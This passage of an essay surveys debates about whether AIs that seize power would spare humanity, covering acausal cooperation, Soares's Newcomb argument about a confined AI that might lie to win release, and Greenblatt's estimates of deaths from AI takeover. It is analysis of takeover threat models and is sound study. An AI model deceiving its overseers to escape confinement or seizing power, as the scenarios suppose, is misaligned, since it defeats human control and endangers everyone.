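The gain shrinks roughly with the square of p, because fewer agents help you and each helps you less. It shrinks more slowly if returns diminish faster.

The weak are not parties to this bargain. A goal gets weight only from agents who hold it and have resources, so humans would count only if powerful agents somewhere cared about creatures like us. Still, the one hundredth of a percent in the last row would be more than enough, since it is 100,000 times the billionth of an AI's resources that sparing humans might take. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano suggests that this kind of cooperation is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to some evolved civilization. Soares answers that the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever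 he has looked at it closely.

A less dismissive objection is that the distant agents who care about humans might not want their share spent here. Soares notes elsewhere that they could create happy lives with the fewest resources wherever friendly agents are already in charge. Treutlein also shows that cooperation between two groups can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Humans could be that third group, since two kinds of AI might easily agree on a use for the Earth that neither would have pursued alone.

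The theory also has its own version of the folk theorem. Any outcome that every type of agent prefers to acting alone can be an equilibrium among agents who treat their choices as evidence. Again, this result covers only parties who gain from cooperating.

### Shared rules

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks people have paid too much attention to deals between pairs of distant civilizations. In *Acausal normalcy* ("acausal" means without causal contact), he argues that people would do better to work out which rules nearly all civilizations could accept, and follow those. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something like this.

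He expects respect for boundaries to be one widely acceptable rule. It means not crossing a boundary without the consent of whoever is on the other side. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Very different minds could recognize such boundaries, so they could arrive at the same rule without discussing it.

This rule would benefit the weak, because a fence marks a boundary whether or not its owner can defend it. But Critch leaves the detailed argument for the rule for later, and he doesn't claim that it would be self-enforcing. People often break such rules, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them.

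In the comments, Wei Dai asks why civilizations would settle on rules about boundaries instead of merging their goals and pursuing them together. Dai adds that many of these civilizations might be AIs that their makers never meant to create. Critch replies that merging goals is itself risky and needs rules about boundaries, since a party could exaggerate its preferences to get more than its share. This gives parties with something to merge a reason to be careful with each other, but much less reason to be careful with someone who brings nothing. Another commenter expects aggressive expanders to end up with most of the resources, and therefore most of the influence over any rules.

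### Better reasoning doesn't make an agent generous

Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, denies that it would lead an AI to leave humans anything. He thinks people have mistaken a theory about getting what you want for one about being nice.

Soares illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. He thinks you should take just the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But if somebody filled the box without trying to predict you, you should take both. In the same way, his ideal reasoner cooperates with a copy of itself but defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move is fixed whatever anyone does.

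Soares thinks humans would be in the position of the rock. In his example, some people have an AI locked up and will release it if it promises them half the universe. (He doubts that they could keep it locked up, but sets that aside.) They study the AI, put the chance that it will keep its word at 50 percent, and accept those odds. They would also have released a traitor that looked the same to them, and the traitor would get twice as many paperclips as an honest AI. Honesty would benefit the AI only if people understood it well enough to tell the difference. Soares says that people who understood AI that well could build a kind one and wouldn't need a bargain.

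This argument is convincing if the AI would have to give up half the universe. It is less clearly right for tiny shares, because even a very small chance that the humans could tell the difference might justify giving up so little. Soares replies that although one star system is only about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, a superintelligence could become certain to that degree that nobody had understood it. That would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide. Whether or not he is right about the number, the AI in his example gives people nothing unless it expects more paperclips in return. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would have a reason to give them something even if it expected nothing back.

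### How little care is enough?

Hume thought that only compassion restrains people who have nothing to fear. In standard dictator games, most people given money to divide leave some for a stranger. The debate about AI is over whether a tiny amount of compassion would be enough for an AI to spare us, given how little it would lose by doing so.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but says that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random until he had nothing left, he would make only about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. If an AI does care about people, the Sun's size hardly matters, because all living human bodies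 together use only about 800 billion watts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Christiano agrees that the AI needs some motive, but he thinks a sufficient one is easier to come by. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion by about a month, so even a very faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain from ignoring us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He says people would willingly spend more than that on all kinds of things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

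He gives his reasons in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures are powerless. We are also the only intelligent species we have observed, so it would be odd to feel certain that other minds care a million times less. A mind with many messy preferences also has many chances to include a kind one. If an AI had 1,000 separate motives, each with a one in 1,000 chance of favoring human survival, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent.

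That calculation assumes the motives are independent. If they all came from the same source, so that either all or none of them favored us, the chance would still be one in 1,000. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, though Christiano is surely right that we can't rule out independence.

How people treat animals can be read either way. They spend some money on animal welfare and vastly more on eating animals. Christiano would say that we kill cows because we gain something substantial by it, and that his claim covers only harm that gains the strong party almost nothing. This is a fair reply, but it means that human kindness is reassuring only while c stays tiny.

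### Care of the right kind

Soares thinks human kindness came from unusual circumstances. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he notes that people can often tell when someone who wants to make a deal doesn't really care about them, and that this puts the uncaring person at a disadvantage. Genuine care was therefore useful to our ancestors. AI systems develop differently, so he sees no reason to expect the same outcome.

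Christiano answers that if a string of accidents made humans kind, other minds will have had their own accidents. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward the systems for behaving kindly. He gives more weight to the difference that evolution shaped our kindness before we were clever enough to work out when it benefited us, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. But he thinks continued training would remove kindness only if kindness were a handicap during training.

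Soares's second argument doesn't depend on where kindness comes from. He argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is to get an AI to want what we want it to want. In his view, the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and that is no easier when it only has to care a little. For example, an AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting their every wish, which he expects would ruin all but the most careful of them. Or it might try to give a baby what the baby wants, though it isn't clear whether that includes growing up.

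Christiano thinks this makes the target look narrower than it is. Someone who tries to help a weaker species and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else. He doesn't think the helper has to solve the philosophy of well-being to avoid murdering everyone. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's view and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep people alive but change them in some way it preferred.

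Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about bare survival. People's wish not to die is simple, and an AI that cares at all about what they want could hardly miss it. His case is weaker that such an AI would leave people with a future they would be glad of. Another participant asks why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also take a trace of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, and thinks being killed might be better than living with the combined results of its desires. Christiano accepts that an AI could want things for us that we would hate. He rejects only the claim that it would probably be indifferent.

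### Putting numbers on it

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates what would happen if AIs that defied their developers' intentions seized power. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent, and expects about half of all people to die on average. He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
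|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AIs kill people to gain or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| The AIs want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |

Slight care matters mainly in the first row. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough. He raises this a little because the AIs might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly.

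The 85 percent estimate covers AIs that spare people out of kindness and AIs that spare them because someone else might reward it, such as aliens they meet later or distant agents they cooperate with on evidential grounds. A reader who accepts the general argument replies that the figure should be 10 to 15 percent. This reader gives about 1 percent to preferences left over from training, 1 percent to deals with humans in other branches of history, and most of the rest to aliens. Greenblatt's 70 percent would then fall to about 10 percent. Neither Greenblatt nor the reader has much evidence for the figure they disagree about, though the conclusion depends on it. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

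A small motive might also protect less than it seems to. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers. The scans might take only a trillionth of its resources. (He counts scanning as death unless the people concerned would accept it.)

### How slight care could fail

Christiano and Greenblatt both warn that an impatient AI might not wait. A patient AI that waits a month loses about one sixty-billionth of the space it could ever reach, based on Toby Ord's yearly figure. An AI that values each year 5 percent less than the one before loses 0.4 percent of everything it cares about, a share about 250 million times as large. In earlier examples, patience gave strong parties a reason to replace or eliminate weak ones, but here it favors the weak party. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs have less to gain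 from seizing power and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

Competition could have the same effect on AIs that are perfectly patient. If several are racing to claim space, one that slows down by a few days may lose a large share of it to the others. Suppose sparing the Earth would hand a rival 1 percent of everything. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything for us wouldn't give up 1 percent, which is ten million times as much. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to get so far ahead that any such contest would be short.

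Correlated decisions could still help the weak, but only if the strong already cared about them a little. AIs that each cared slightly about humans would all prefer that every one of them slow down. Unlike the landowner and the villagers, they would be in a true prisoner's dilemma, each facing the same choice. If they reasoned alike, superrationality might lead them to spare the Earth together, even though none would do it alone. They might also agree to spare it, if each could check that the others were keeping their word.

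The AI might also never get around to helping us. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main business. He thinks a capable AI is unlikely to neglect us in this way, though.

The hardest problem to rule out is that an AI might care about something like humans but find a version it likes better. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion of Soares's post, expects that a mind which thought carefully about kindness would stop favoring creatures that happen to exist, and might prefer to create others it found more appealing. He suspects he would reach the same view. Another commenter hates factory farming and would spend much of a personal fortune to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

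Christiano doubts that people would give up nearly all of their concern for existing creatures if they had longer to think. Most of us seem to feel obligations to particular people that we couldn't meet by creating happier ones. An AI could be kind in its own way but lack that feeling, and so might replace existing people with happier ones.
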